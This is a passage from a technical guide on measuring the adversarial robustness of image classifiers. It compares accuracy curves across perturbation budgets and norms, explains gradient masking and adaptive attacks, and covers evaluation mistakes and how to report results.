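The small MNIST network that Hummel and colleagues attacked with PGD lost 43 points of accuracy between ε = 0.10 and 0.15, so for 43% of the test images, PGD first succeeded in that range. An increase of 0.01 there lowered accuracy by about 8.5 points, compared with about 1.2 points between 0.02 and 0.05, so the exact ε matters a great deal between 0.10 and 0.15.

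A minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve of error rate against budget at once. With a fixed-budget attack, the tester can repeat the test at several budgets. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) instead uses a binary search to find the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds on each image.

A tester who repeats the attack should count an image as an error at every ε above the one where it first failed. Otherwise a weak attack can produce a curve that rises, as FGSM does on models with epsilon overfitting. One such CIFAR-10 model from Teymourian and colleagues had 38.17% accuracy under FGSM at 3/255 but 91.33% at 5/255, where the true figure can be no higher than at 3/255. (PGD put it at 0.04%.)

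### Undefended and defended models

An undefended model's robust accuracy usually falls to zero at an ε far below the standard budget. Dong and colleagues attacked several CIFAR-10 models with iterative FGSM. The table gives the median L∞ distance to an error, which is also the ε at which robust accuracy drops below 50%.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Median distance | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
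| Undefended ResNet-56 | 92.6% | 0.5/255 | 0.0% |
| The same network with JPEG compression of the input | 80.9% | 2.0/255 | 3.2% |
| PGD training | 87.3% | 7.7/255 | 48.3% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 9.4/255 | 56.8% |

TRADES is a form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between the model's outputs for clean and attacked images.

The undefended network misclassifies half of the images at a budget of about half a brightness step (0.5/255), a sixteenth of the usual budget. After PGD training, reaching the same error rate takes a budget about 15 times larger, but clean accuracy drops by 5 points. A smaller undefended network that Risse and colleagues tested got 60% of images wrong at 1/255 and 99% at 4/255.

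A tester who tries only 8/255 therefore can't tell one undefended model from another. One solution is to test smaller budgets. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) offers another, a measure called sparsity, which reflects how hard it is to find a damaging perturbation when the search is limited to certain directions. For an undefended ResNet-18, accuracy dropped to zero at a small L2 budget, while sparsity fell much more slowly. Sparsity also showed that adversarial training helped at budgets far larger than the one used in training, where accuracy was at or near zero for both defended and undefended models.

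### Beyond the training budget

The adversarial training loss does not reward a model for resisting perturbations larger than the training ε. Mądry and colleagues tested each of their two trained networks at many budgets. Accuracy at budgets below the training value was at least as high as at that value. On MNIST, it dropped sharply just past the training value of 0.3.

*Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) reports 2.6% accuracy for that MNIST network at 0.4. At 0.3, its accuracy was 88.50% even under AutoAttack. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) reports that the accuracy of another MNIST network trained at 0.3 fell from 91% at 0.3 to 15% or 30% at 0.4 (the paper's table and text give different figures).

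Accuracy on MNIST doesn't have to show such a sharp drop. The Voronoi paper replaces the fixed training budget with a region around each image that stops halfway to images of other classes, and its network kept 76.3% accuracy at a budget of 0.4. Robustness at that budget may not be desirable, though, because perturbations of that size can turn one digit into another.

Risse and colleagues suggest that training can overfit to a particular ε. A training method may push the decision boundary only just beyond the budget, so the model scores well at that ε but isn't much more robust in general. Their curves for two models, trained at 0.1 on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), changed slope at about 0.1, which is consistent with this kind of overfitting but doesn't prove it.

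Two models can have similar error rates at one budget and very different ones at the next. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* compares three small Fashion-MNIST networks using 20-step PGD with three restarts.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Accuracy at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

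At 0.1, the two defended networks are 2 points apart, and at 0.2 they are 60 points apart.

Accuracy falls more evenly on CIFAR-10. Teymourian and colleagues trained a network with ten-step PGD at 8/255 and tested it with PGD. Its accuracy was 70.50% at 3/255, 63.10% at 5/255, 45.94% at 9/255, 30.32% at 13/255 and 16.96% at 17/255. It lost between 3.3 and 4.3 percentage points for each 1/255 added to the budget, with no visible break at 8/255. The 2020 paper on large perturbations similarly reports 53% at 8/255, 18% at 16/255 and 1% at 32/255 for a network trained at 8/255.

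The choice of attack also matters more as ε grows. For the PGD-trained network of Teymourian and colleagues, accuracy under FGSM and PGD differed by 0.4 percentage points at ε = 3/255 and by 14.5 points at 17/255. Testing with FGSM alone would have made the network look almost twice as accurate at 17/255 as it was under PGD.

### The price of training for a larger budget

A developer who expects larger perturbations can train with a larger ε, but this usually lowers accuracy on clean images. Teymourian and colleagues measured this drop on CIFAR-10, training each model and testing it against ten-step PGD at the same ε. They trained models with N-FGSM, a single-step method that adds strong random noise to the image before the FGSM step, and with their own method, SORA, which adjusts the step size to the curvature of the loss.

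| ε in training and testing | N-FGSM, clean | N-FGSM, attacked | SORA, clean | SORA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 87.4% | 66.4% | 87.9% | 66.9% |
| 8/255 | 79.1% | 48.7% | 79.9% | 48.6% |
| 12/255 | 69.4% | 37.5% | 72.2% | 37.3% |
| 16/255 | 61.2% | 29.2% | 67.7% | 27.1% |

Each row describes different models, so the table does not show how a single model's accuracy changes with the budget. Measuring the effect of a larger training budget requires comparing two models at the same ε. The N-FGSM model trained at 8/255 had 27.9% accuracy at 13/255 and 14.2% at 17/255, which suggests about 18% at 16/255. Training at 16/255 raised accuracy at that ε to 29.2%, a gain of about 11 points, but lowered accuracy on clean images by 18 points.

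The model trained at 16/255 is also worse at small budgets. Its accuracy is 61.2% on unperturbed images and can only fall as the budget grows, while the model trained at 8/255 still had 61.35% at 5/255. The two accuracy curves must therefore cross somewhere between 5/255 and 16/255. Which model is better depends on how large the perturbations will be, and if most images are unperturbed, training at the larger budget sacrifices a lot of accuracy.

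The trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack depends partly on the training method. At 16/255, SORA's clean accuracy was 6.5 points higher than N-FGSM's, and its accuracy under attack was only 2 points lower. Some methods fail completely at larger budgets. MultiGrad, another single-step method, had 36.7% accuracy under attack when trained at 12/255 and 0.0% at 16/255. Its clean accuracy at 16/255 was 74.9%, the second highest of the four methods compared, so measuring clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the failure.

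Training with a larger budget can also reduce accuracy on ordinary corrupted images. *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) used the corrupted images in CIFAR-10-C to test CIFAR-10 models trained at different budgets. Models trained at ε = 2/255 had the highest average accuracy, and accuracy fell on almost all corruptions once the training ε exceeded 1/255 or 2/255.

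Training with a larger ε can improve robustness with little loss of clean accuracy. The Fashion-MNIST network trained at 0.2 was only 1.6 points less accurate on clean images than the one trained at 0.1, and it was more accurate under attack even at 0.1. On CIFAR-10, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that training at 1.1 or 1.2 times the test budget of 8/255 can improve robustness slightly.

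As the budget grows, the perturbations eventually change what the picture shows. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) used an L∞ budget of 0.125, or 32/255, to produce visible changes in CIFAR-10 images. According to the paper, training against such strong attacks would be impossible because they can change an image's true class.

### When curves cross

The ranking of two models can change with the budget ε unless one model's curve lies above the other's at every ε. Risse and colleagues give a simple example with two classifiers that separate some toy data perfectly. At a budget of ε, the first makes errors on half of the points and the second on none. At 2ε, the first still makes errors on half, but the second makes errors on all of them. Risse and colleagues also prove that, for any two lists of budgets with no value in common, a dataset and two classifiers can be constructed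 so that one classifier does better at every budget on the first list and the other does better at every budget on the second.

The accuracy curves of real models also cross as the budget changes. These are the PGD accuracies of five CIFAR-10 models that Teymourian and colleagues trained with a budget of 8/255. ATAS adapts the step size during training, and GradAlign encourages the model's gradients to point the same way throughout the budget.

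| Training method | 3/255 | 5/255 | 9/255 | 13/255 | 17/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 74.3% | 60.8% | 36.6% | 16.6% | 6.2% |
| GradAlign | 71.6% | 61.6% | 42.0% | 23.4% | 10.5% |
| PGD, ten steps | 70.5% | 63.1% | 45.9% | 30.3% | 17.0% |
| N-FGSM | 69.1% | 61.4% | 44.3% | 27.9% | 14.2% |
| TRADES | 69.1% | 61.2% | 45.9% | 32.6% | 20.1% |

ATAS is the best of the five at 3/255 and the worst from 5/255 onwards. PGD training and TRADES are nearly tied at 9/255, close to the usual budget, but TRADES leads by 3 points at 17/255. Dong and colleagues found the opposite change at larger budgets, where TRADES led PGD training at ε = 0.05 but fell behind it at 0.15. They tested other networks, so the results don't conflict.

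Whether two classifiers' error curves cross can also depend on the norm, as Risse and colleagues show. For a linear classifier with two classes, an image's distance to the boundary is its score divided by the L1 norm of the weights when measured in L∞, or by their L2 norm when measured in L2. The ratio of the two distances is the same for every image, so a classifier's L∞ and L2 curves differ only in scale. But this ratio differs between classifiers, so changing the norm rescales their curves by different amounts.

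### Thirty models in four norms

Scionis and colleagues ran the largest recent study of such curves. They attacked 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, using 1,000 images per model and the L0, L1, L2 and L∞ norms. For each norm, they combined several minimum-norm attacks and kept the shortest distance any of them found for each image.

To choose the combination, they started with no attacks and repeatedly added the run that brought the curves closest to the best known ones, relative to the compute it used. They measured compute in queries, each a single forward or backward pass, and stopped at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. They chose the attacks using 17 of the models and checked them on the other 13.

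The 12,000-query combinations produced curves at least as close to the best known ones as AutoAttack's on all 13 of those models in L1, on 12 in L2 and on 10 in L∞. At the usual budgets, their advantage was smaller, and in L∞ AutoAttack found slightly more errors, with robust accuracy 0.2 percentage points lower on average.

They then ranked the models by their accuracy under AutoAttack at ten budgets. In L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places as ε varied. In L∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places. Some of these moves may be due to sampling error, because with 1,000 images the margin of error on a robust accuracy near 50% is about 3 points, and several models differ by less than that.

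At the usual L2 budget of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 model trained only against L∞ attacks had 70.3% accuracy, while a model trained against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together had 58.9%. At larger L2 budgets, the second model was more accurate.

### The Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues propose a score that doesn't depend on choosing one ε. Their Defense Optimality Index (DOI) compares the area under a model's curve with the area under a "defence frontier", the curve of an imaginary model that does as well on each image as the group's best model for that image.

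Suppose two models have these L2 distances on four images.

| Image | Model A | Model B | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The area under a curve equals the mean distance, because an image with a distance of 0.6 counts as correct at every budget from 0 up to 0.6. The scores are therefore

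DOI of A = 0.60 / 0.85 = 71%

DOI of B = 0.70 / 0.85 = 82%

At a perturbation budget of 0.5, classifier A has 75% robust accuracy and classifier B has 50%. At 0.8, A drops to 0% and B stays at 50%. B gets the higher DOI because its lead at large budgets outweighs A's lead at small ones.

The score depends on which models are in the group. Suppose a third model has distances of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.7. It is the weakest of the three on average, but it raises the frontier on image 4 from 1.3 to 1.7 and the frontier's mean from 0.85 to 0.95. A's score falls to 63% and B's to 74%, although neither model has changed. Their order can't change because both areas are divided by the same number, so a DOI ranking is a ranking by mean distance to the nearest known error. To keep the percentages comparable, Scionis and colleagues publish a fixed group of reference models.

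On CIFAR-10 in L∞, the three leading models had 67.9%, 67.8% and 66.7% robust accuracy at 8/255, but DOI scores of 83.8%, 83.7% and 87.7%. The model ranked third at this usual budget ranks first by DOI. On ImageNet, two models differed by one image at 4/255 (54.1% and 54.0%), but their DOI scores were 75.0% and 83.9%.

A good score in one norm is a poor predictor of scores in the others. Of 20 CIFAR-10 models, the one that ranked first in L∞ ranked 16th in L2. A model trained against L1 attacks ranked first in L1 and third in both L0 and L2, but 16th in L∞. On ImageNet, however, three models from the same research group ranked near the top in all four norms.

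The curves can also save compute. Additional queries can only lower a model's curve, so if a new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established model's curve after 12,000, the tester can reject the new model without running the remaining queries. However, all the attacks rely on gradients, so a model with gradient masking may get a curve that is too high.

### The case for one agreed ε

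The DOI doesn't require choosing an ε because it gives equal weight to every budget up to the one at which the frontier reaches zero. That range can include perturbations that are irrelevant to the application or that change the true label. In the example, someone who never expects an L2 perturbation above 0.5 should choose model A, despite its lower DOI. Scionis and colleagues advise users to consider where on the curve robustness matters most to them.

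An agreed ε also lets researchers compare a result, such as 70% robust accuracy at 8/255, with years of earlier ones, and the result doesn't depend on which other models exist. Fixing ε in advance stops a developer from testing ten values and reporting only the most flattering one. A fixed-budget attack can also use all its compute on a single ε, which may be why AutoAttack still did slightly better in L∞ at the usual budgets.

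However, developers can tune their models to an agreed ε, and a single result at ε = 0.3 would not have shown the sharp drop in the MNIST network's accuracy. The simplest solution is to publish the whole curve and mark the agreed ε on it. Readers can then compare the marked point with earlier work and use the rest of the curve to see whether the result depends on that budget.

### Which images fail first

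Defended models mostly fail on the same images. Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, attacked 17 defended CIFAR-10 models with APGD. Of the 10,000 test images, 2,471 were misclassified by every model and 3,319 by none. If each model had failed on a random 45% of the images, practically no image would have been misclassified by all 17. Some images are evidently much harder to defend than others, whatever the training method.

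Robustness also differs by class. The images that fooled no model were often planes, cars, horses, ships and trucks, while those that fooled every model were mostly birds, cats, deer and dogs. A model with an overall robust accuracy of 60% can therefore still get almost every image of one class wrong under attack. Anyone who cares about a particular class should plot a separate curve for it.

### Which wrong labels appear

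With a small budget ε, an attacker can push an image only into the nearest wrong class, and a larger budget brings more classes within reach. In the 2016 Carlini-Wagner tests on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, reaching the hardest wrong class took, on average, an L2 perturbation three times as large as reaching the easiest. At a budget of 0.2, an attacker could often cause an error but could seldom choose which wrong label the network gave. At 0.5, the usual budget, the attacker could often get even the least likely label.

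Ordinary untargeted attacks mostly produce wrong labels that are related to the right one. Schwinn and colleagues found that defended models mostly confused pairs of classes, mistaking each for the other. The paired classes either look alike, such as cats and dogs or cars and trucks, or tend to share a background, such as planes and ships.

ImageNet has many closely related classes, including well over a hundred kinds of dog. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021) took 19,025 images that seven undefended networks had all labelled correctly, attacked them on one network with PGD and Carlini-Wagner, and examined the errors they caused in another. In 71% of the 289,244 successful cases, the wrong label was already among the model's five most likely classes for the clean image.

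| Group of classes | Classes in the group | Errors that stay in the group | Expected if wrong labels were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and their relatives | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Cats and their relatives | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |

Ozbulak and colleagues ask whether mistaking one brown dog breed for another should count as much as misreading a road sign. The breed mistake probably matters less in a photo library, where a tester could count only errors that put an image outside its group of similar classes, such as dog breeds. A targeted attack is the better test when one particular mistake would be dangerous, because an untargeted attack usually stops at the nearest wrong label even if a worse one is also within the budget.

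There is little evidence on how the mix of wrong labels changes with ε. Ozbulak and colleagues ran PGD at only one budget, 38/255, and stopped each attack as soon as it succeeded, which favours classes close to the original. Schwinn and colleagues compared the models' errors without varying ε. Neither study shows whether a model that confuses dog breeds at 2/255 labels dogs as trucks at 16/255. The Carlini-Wagner distances show that an attacker could cause such errors, but they don't show how often an untargeted attack causes them.

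### Confidence in the wrong label

In a fixed-budget attack, a larger ε generally makes the model more confident in its error, because the attack keeps raising the loss after the label has changed. A minimum-norm attack stops close to the decision boundary.

Suppose a model has two classes, and an image has a margin of 1 that falls by 5 for each unit of L2 distance. The probability of the wrong label under the best attack is

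1 / (1 + e^(1 − 5ε))

The classifier's confidence in the wrong label is 50% at ε = 0.2, where the label changes, 82% at 0.5 and 98% at 1.0. A system that sends every answer below 90% confidence to a person would catch the error at 0.5 but miss it at 1.0. An attacker who knows about the threshold needs a budget of about 0.64 to get past it, more than three times the budget that changes the label.

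Real models vary widely in confidence even before an attack. Schwinn and colleagues found that average confidence on clean images was about 67% for most of the defended models, but about 95% for two of them. A confidence threshold that catches many errors in one model may therefore catch few in another. Published figures rarely show how confidence changes with the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues, for example, reported confidence at only one ε for each model.

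## Checking and reporting a result

A tester can often tell a robust model from a failed attack by looking for results that would be impossible if the attack worked properly.

### Checks in the order of the work

Before looking at accuracy under attack, the tester should save the attacked images and measure them with a separate program. For an L∞ budget of 8/255, no pixel value should differ from the original by more than 8 on the 0–255 scale. The same program should recompute the clean accuracy, because wrong normalisation or a shuffled list of labels causes errors even without an attack.

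*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) recommends a separate program because of a mistake in its first version. The attack ran in stages, and each stage measured ε from the previous stage's output instead of the original image. The perturbations grew to ten times the permitted size, so the defence looked weaker than it was.

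The next check compares PGD with FGSM. PGD can produce any perturbation that FGSM can, so it should cause at least as many errors. If it doesn't, the steps may be too short, too long or too few. The software may also return the last image PGD reached instead of the most damaging one, a fault that *Evaluating the Evaluators* reports in many libraries. Plotting the loss after each step helps find the cause. A loss that jumps up and down suggests the steps are too long, while one that stays flat from the start suggests the gradient is useless.

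The tester should then double the number of steps. If this causes more errors, the attack had not converged. Carlini and colleagues report that white-box attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally need fewer than 100 or 1,000 steps, although one defence took a million. Ten steps can be far too few, as the collapse in ViT-B/16's accuracy between 10 and 200 steps showed.

The error rate should not fall as ε grows, because a larger budget still allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. A drop of one or two misclassified images can come from the random starts. A larger drop means that the attack is failing at the larger budget, as it did on the ballot classifier that Mahmood and colleagues tested.

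At a very large ε, accuracy should fall to chance or below. An L∞ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image grey, so a good attack should reduce accuracy to 0%, the expected figure given in *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022). Carlini and colleagues note that the median L2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with another label is below 9, so no model can have a larger median distance to an error.

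White-box attacks should also succeed more often than attacks that use less information about the model. To check this, the tester can create adversarial images on a similar model and try them on the one under test, or use a gradient-free method such as Square Attack. If either finds errors that PGD misses, the tester needs a better white-box attack, because someone with the weights could run these attacks too. Croce and colleagues built this check into AutoAttack, which prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks. They added it because of the CIFAR-10 defence with a discontinuous output, whose developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy.

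Random noise of the same norm should cause the fewest errors. For an L∞ test, the tester can draw each change at random between −ε and ε. For an L2 test, the length of the Gaussian noise has to match the budget. A budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to σ = 0.5/√3072, or about 0.009, far below the mildest noise level in CIFAR-10-C. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand draws on each of about a hundred images. If any draw causes an error on an image that PGD failed to break, PGD missed an adversarial example that random sampling could find.

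### Gradient masking

Many of these checks test for gradient masking, which makes the model's gradient useless for finding adversarial images. FGSM and PGD then return images that the model still labels correctly, and the tester counts them as evidence of robustness.

Rounding pixel values is a simple way to hide a perturbation's effect from the gradient. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest of eight levels, 1/7 apart, before the image reaches the classifier. A pixel at 0.340 becomes 2/7, or 0.286. Raising it to 0.341 doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero, as it is for almost every other pixel. But raising the original value by 0.018 takes it past the halfway point of 0.357, and it rounds to 3/7, or 0.429. The classifier then receives a change of 0.143, about eight times what the attacker added.

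In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attack defences that lack a useful gradient by running the real defence forwards and substituting a similar smooth function when they compute the gradient. They call this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). For rounding, the substitute can return its input unchanged, so its slope is 1. For defences with random components, they average the gradient over many random draws, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT).

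"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference, whose developers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on gradients being unusable to an attacker. The paper's new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. Three of the seven, all tested at an L∞ budget of 0.031, show how large the errors in the claimed robustness were.

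| Defence | Why the gradient fails | Method | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | Each pixel value becomes a string of zeros and ones | BPDA | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | A single gradient fits only one random choice | EOT | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | A long computation cleans the image first, and the gradient vanishes | BPDA | 46% | 9% |

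In the original tests of thermometer encoding, adversarial images made on a different model lowered accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%. This was a warning that the white-box attack was weak. Athalye and colleagues later found that adding the encoding made the model less robust than adversarial training alone, which gave 47% accuracy in their tests. The model with the encoding had been trained against a weak attack, so it hadn't learned to resist a strong one.

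Some newer defences have the same problem. *Keep It Real* (2025) tests defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One of them, based on a compression model called Hyperprior, showed gradient masking and was vulnerable to attacks designed to overcome it. Another, which produces more realistic reconstructions, lost little accuracy under the same attacks. PGD with the true gradient was the best or nearly the best attack on it, as expected when gradients aren't masked. But at 16/255 an attack with approximate gradients sometimes did better, so a model that passes the checks at one budget may need checking again at a larger one.

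### Why each defence needs its own attack

An adaptive attack is one that a tester designs after studying how a particular defence works. Standard attacks worked on earlier models, but a new defence may break an assumption they rely on.

Zhang and colleagues, for example, tested a defence that makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, predicts the label from several layers of the network, and combines the predictions with a rule called CrossMax. It had 88.9% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. They attacked it with a perturbation size of 8/255 and improved the attack in stages.

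| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax, with the images then tried on the real model | 32.6% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% |

Replacing CrossMax with a plain average made the biggest difference of any single change. Someone who ran only AutoAttack would have had no reason to try it. None of the techniques was new, but choosing them required knowing which parts of the defence interfered with the gradient.

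Even developers who try adaptive attacks can miss the right one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one far below what its developers had claimed. Nearly all the developers had run adaptive attacks, but they often reused one designed for an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues generally succeeded with simpler attacks, often by targeting only the component most important to the defence or by choosing a better loss. They conclude that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

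Some researchers still calculate attacks without accounting for the defence. In *ReACT-CLIP*, Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026) present a defence that corrects an image's features after CLIP has computed them. They calculate the perturbations on undefended CLIP, arguing that a real attacker may have the public model without knowing what a user has added to it. Their results for 100-step PGD, averaged over nine datasets, include an earlier defence called AOM.

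| Defence | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOM | 51.86% | 57.60% | 61.07% | 46.73% | 12.63% |
| ReACT-CLIP | 64.59% | 58.99% | 63.67% | 63.37% | 64.25% |

AOM is more accurate on images attacked at 4/255 than on clean ones. An attacker who knew about AOM could leave the images unchanged, so its robust accuracy at 4/255 is at most its clean accuracy of 51.86%. An attacker with a budget of 16/255 could use the perturbations made for 1/255, so ReACT-CLIP's robust accuracy at 16/255 is at most 58.99%, and perhaps far lower. Malik and colleagues explain the dip at 1/255 by saying that weakly attacked images are harder to tell apart from clean ones, so the defence leaves some of them uncorrected.

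The results are for an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying that attacker, and call resisting such an attacker a bare minimum. A company might still want to know how well a defence handles perturbations made for the public model, but the 64.25% result does not measure white-box robustness.

### Why passing a checklist isn't enough

The first item on Carlini and colleagues' long checklist for evaluating defences is a warning not to follow it mindlessly. They describe the items as neither necessary nor sufficient. Each one would have exposed a flaw in some past evaluation, but a new defence can fail in a way the list doesn't cover. A useless defence might satisfy every item, while some of the strongest known defences, including the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, do not.

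The checks above largely follow five warning signs of masked gradients described by Athalye and colleagues, who cautioned that the signs might not cover every case. Other researchers then began to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample, a defence that adds random noise to the network's weights and shows none of the five signs. On 100 ImageNet classes at 4/255, it raised accuracy under ten-step PGD from 50.94% to 60.60%. When Popovic and colleagues averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy dropped to 44.50%, below that of the network without the defence.

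A more direct test is to give the attack a problem with a known solution. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes building a copy of the defence that differs as little as possible from the original but has a damaging perturbation planted within the budget. If the attack can't find the planted perturbation, it is too weak, and its failure on the original is little evidence that the original is robust. An attack that passes may still miss other errors. When Zhang and colleagues ran this test on the original evaluation of the CrossMax defence, the attack passed only 60% of the time.

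### Slips with scales, files and averages

A tester who applies an ε of 8/255 to normalised red values allows a change of only 8/255 × 0.229, or about 1.8/255, in the picture. For the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Teymourian and colleagues, this mistake would raise the measured robust accuracy from about 50% to more than 70%.

Mixing up the 0-to-1 and 0-to-255 scales has more obvious effects. An ε of 8 on the 0-to-1 scale lets the attacker replace the whole picture, so accuracy falls to zero. An ε of 8/255 on the 0-to-255 scale lets the attacker change each pixel by only 0.03 of a brightness step, so accuracy hardly changes.

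Saving an image can undo an attack, because an 8-bit file loses changes smaller than half a brightness step. For the undefended ImageNet network that Brendel and colleagues tested, the median L2 distance to an error was 0.13. Spread evenly over the image's 150,528 values, that is less than a tenth of a step per value, and saving the image would restore the original exactly. Rounding can also push a change past the limit ε. At ε = 0.03, a value can move by 7.65 steps, which rounds to 8 steps, or 0.0314. Testers can avoid this by choosing a whole number of steps for ε.

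JPEG compression alters the fine detail in which small perturbations lie, so a tester who saves attacked images as JPEGs has in effect added a defence to the model. PNG files avoid this because their compression is lossless. If the real system compresses its images, the tester should attack the compression and the model together. Athalye and colleagues did this with BPDA and defeated JPEG compression as a defence.

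The choice of library can matter as much as the choice of attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* reports that APGD's AttackBench score on CIFAR-10 was 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. Differences in the loss function or the number of restarts often caused such gaps. A report should therefore name the library and its version.

When testing with several attacks, the tester should count an image as correct only if the model labels it correctly under every attack. Averaging accuracy over the attacks can overstate robustness. Suppose that, out of ten images, attack A fools the model on images 1 to 4 and attack B on images 4 to 7. Accuracy is 60% under each attack, so the tester would report 60% whether they used the average or the stronger attack's result. But an attacker who can choose a different attack for each image fools the model on seven of them, so robust accuracy is at most 30%.

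### Sampling error

A test on 1,000 images estimates accuracy on all the images the tester could have drawn. If the tester chose them at random, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the measured accuracy as a fraction and n is the number of images. At 50% accuracy, this is 3.1 points either way for 1,000 images, 9.8 points for 100 and 1.0 point for 10,000. Zhang and colleagues used only 100 images, so the margin on their 11.3% is about 6 points. That is too wide for a precise figure but narrow enough to rule out 61.8%.

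Two models can be compared more precisely when they are tested on the same images. Suppose that out of 1,000 images, only model A is right on 60, only model B is right on 30, and both are right or both are wrong on the rest. A leads by 3 points, and the margin of error on that difference is about 1.9 points, because the images on which the models agree don't affect it. Comparing the models' separate margins of about 3 points each would make the lead look like chance.

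Testing on more images makes the measured accuracy more precise, but it doesn't correct for a weak attack. If the attack misses half of the errors, the measured accuracy will be too high even on a million images.

### A run that fails the first comparison

Suppose a tester attacks an adversarially trained classifier on 1,000 random CIFAR-10 test images. The model labels 840 clean images correctly. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, FGSM leaves 410 correct (41%) and PGD leaves 550 (55%).

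PGD should not do worse than FGSM, so the model's 55% accuracy under PGD can't be its robust accuracy. The tester first combines the results image by image. FGSM fooled the model on 148 images that it classified correctly under PGD, and PGD fooled it on 8 that it classified correctly under FGSM. The model classified 402 of the 1,000 images correctly under both attacks, so its robust accuracy is at most 40.2%, even before the tester runs any new attack.

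PGD was weaker than FGSM because it didn't use the full perturbation budget. In the saved images, FGSM had changed pixel values by up to 8/255, but PGD had changed none by more than 5/255. The tester had run PGD for ten steps of 0.5/255 from the original image, which add up to only 5/255. If PGD had used the full 8/255 and still been weaker than FGSM, the tester would have had to suspect overly long steps or gradient masking.

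The tester corrects the step size, adds random starts and then tries other attacks.

| Attack | Correct under this attack | Correct under all attacks so far |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 410 | 410 |
| PGD, 10 steps of 0.5/255 | 550 | 402 |
| PGD, 20 steps of 2/255 | 371 | 369 |
| PGD, 100 steps of 1/255, 10 restarts | 356 | 355 |
| PGD, 200 steps of 1/255, 10 restarts | 355 | 354 |
| PGD with the margin as loss, 100 steps of 1/255, 10 restarts | 344 | 341 |
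| Square Attack, 5,000 queries | 402 | 341 |
| Random noise within the budget, 10,000 draws | 829 | 341 |

Increasing the steps from 100 to 200 found one more error, so that attack had nearly converged. Changing the loss found 13 more. Square Attack and random noise found no errors that the gradient attacks had missed. When the tester repeated the strongest attack at other budgets, accuracy fell steadily as the budget grew and reached zero at 64/255. The model has no unusual components that would require a special attack.

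The final figure is 34.1%, with a margin of 2.9 points. The report line could read:

> On 1,000 random CIFAR-10 test images, the classifier had a clean accuracy of 84.0%. Its robust accuracy was at most 34.1% (sampling error ±2.9 points) at L∞ ε = 8/255, measured on the 0-to-1 scale before normalisation. We ran untargeted white-box PGD with cross-entropy loss for 100 and 200 steps, and with margin loss for 100 steps, using a step size of 1/255 and 10 random restarts. We also ran FGSM, shorter PGD runs, Square Attack (5,000 queries) and random noise, and took the worst result across all attacks for each image.

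The tester could also give the attack success rate, which Dong et al. and Gerlach et al. both measure relative to clean accuracy. Here it is 499/840, or 59.4%. Subtracting this from 100% gives 40.6%, which a reader could mistake for robust accuracy.

### What a report must state

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the test or find a mistake in it. Releasing the code and the trained model helps most. Carlini and colleagues report that researchers who examined the ICLR 2018 defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. The written report should include at least the following.

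| Test | Details to state |
|---|---|
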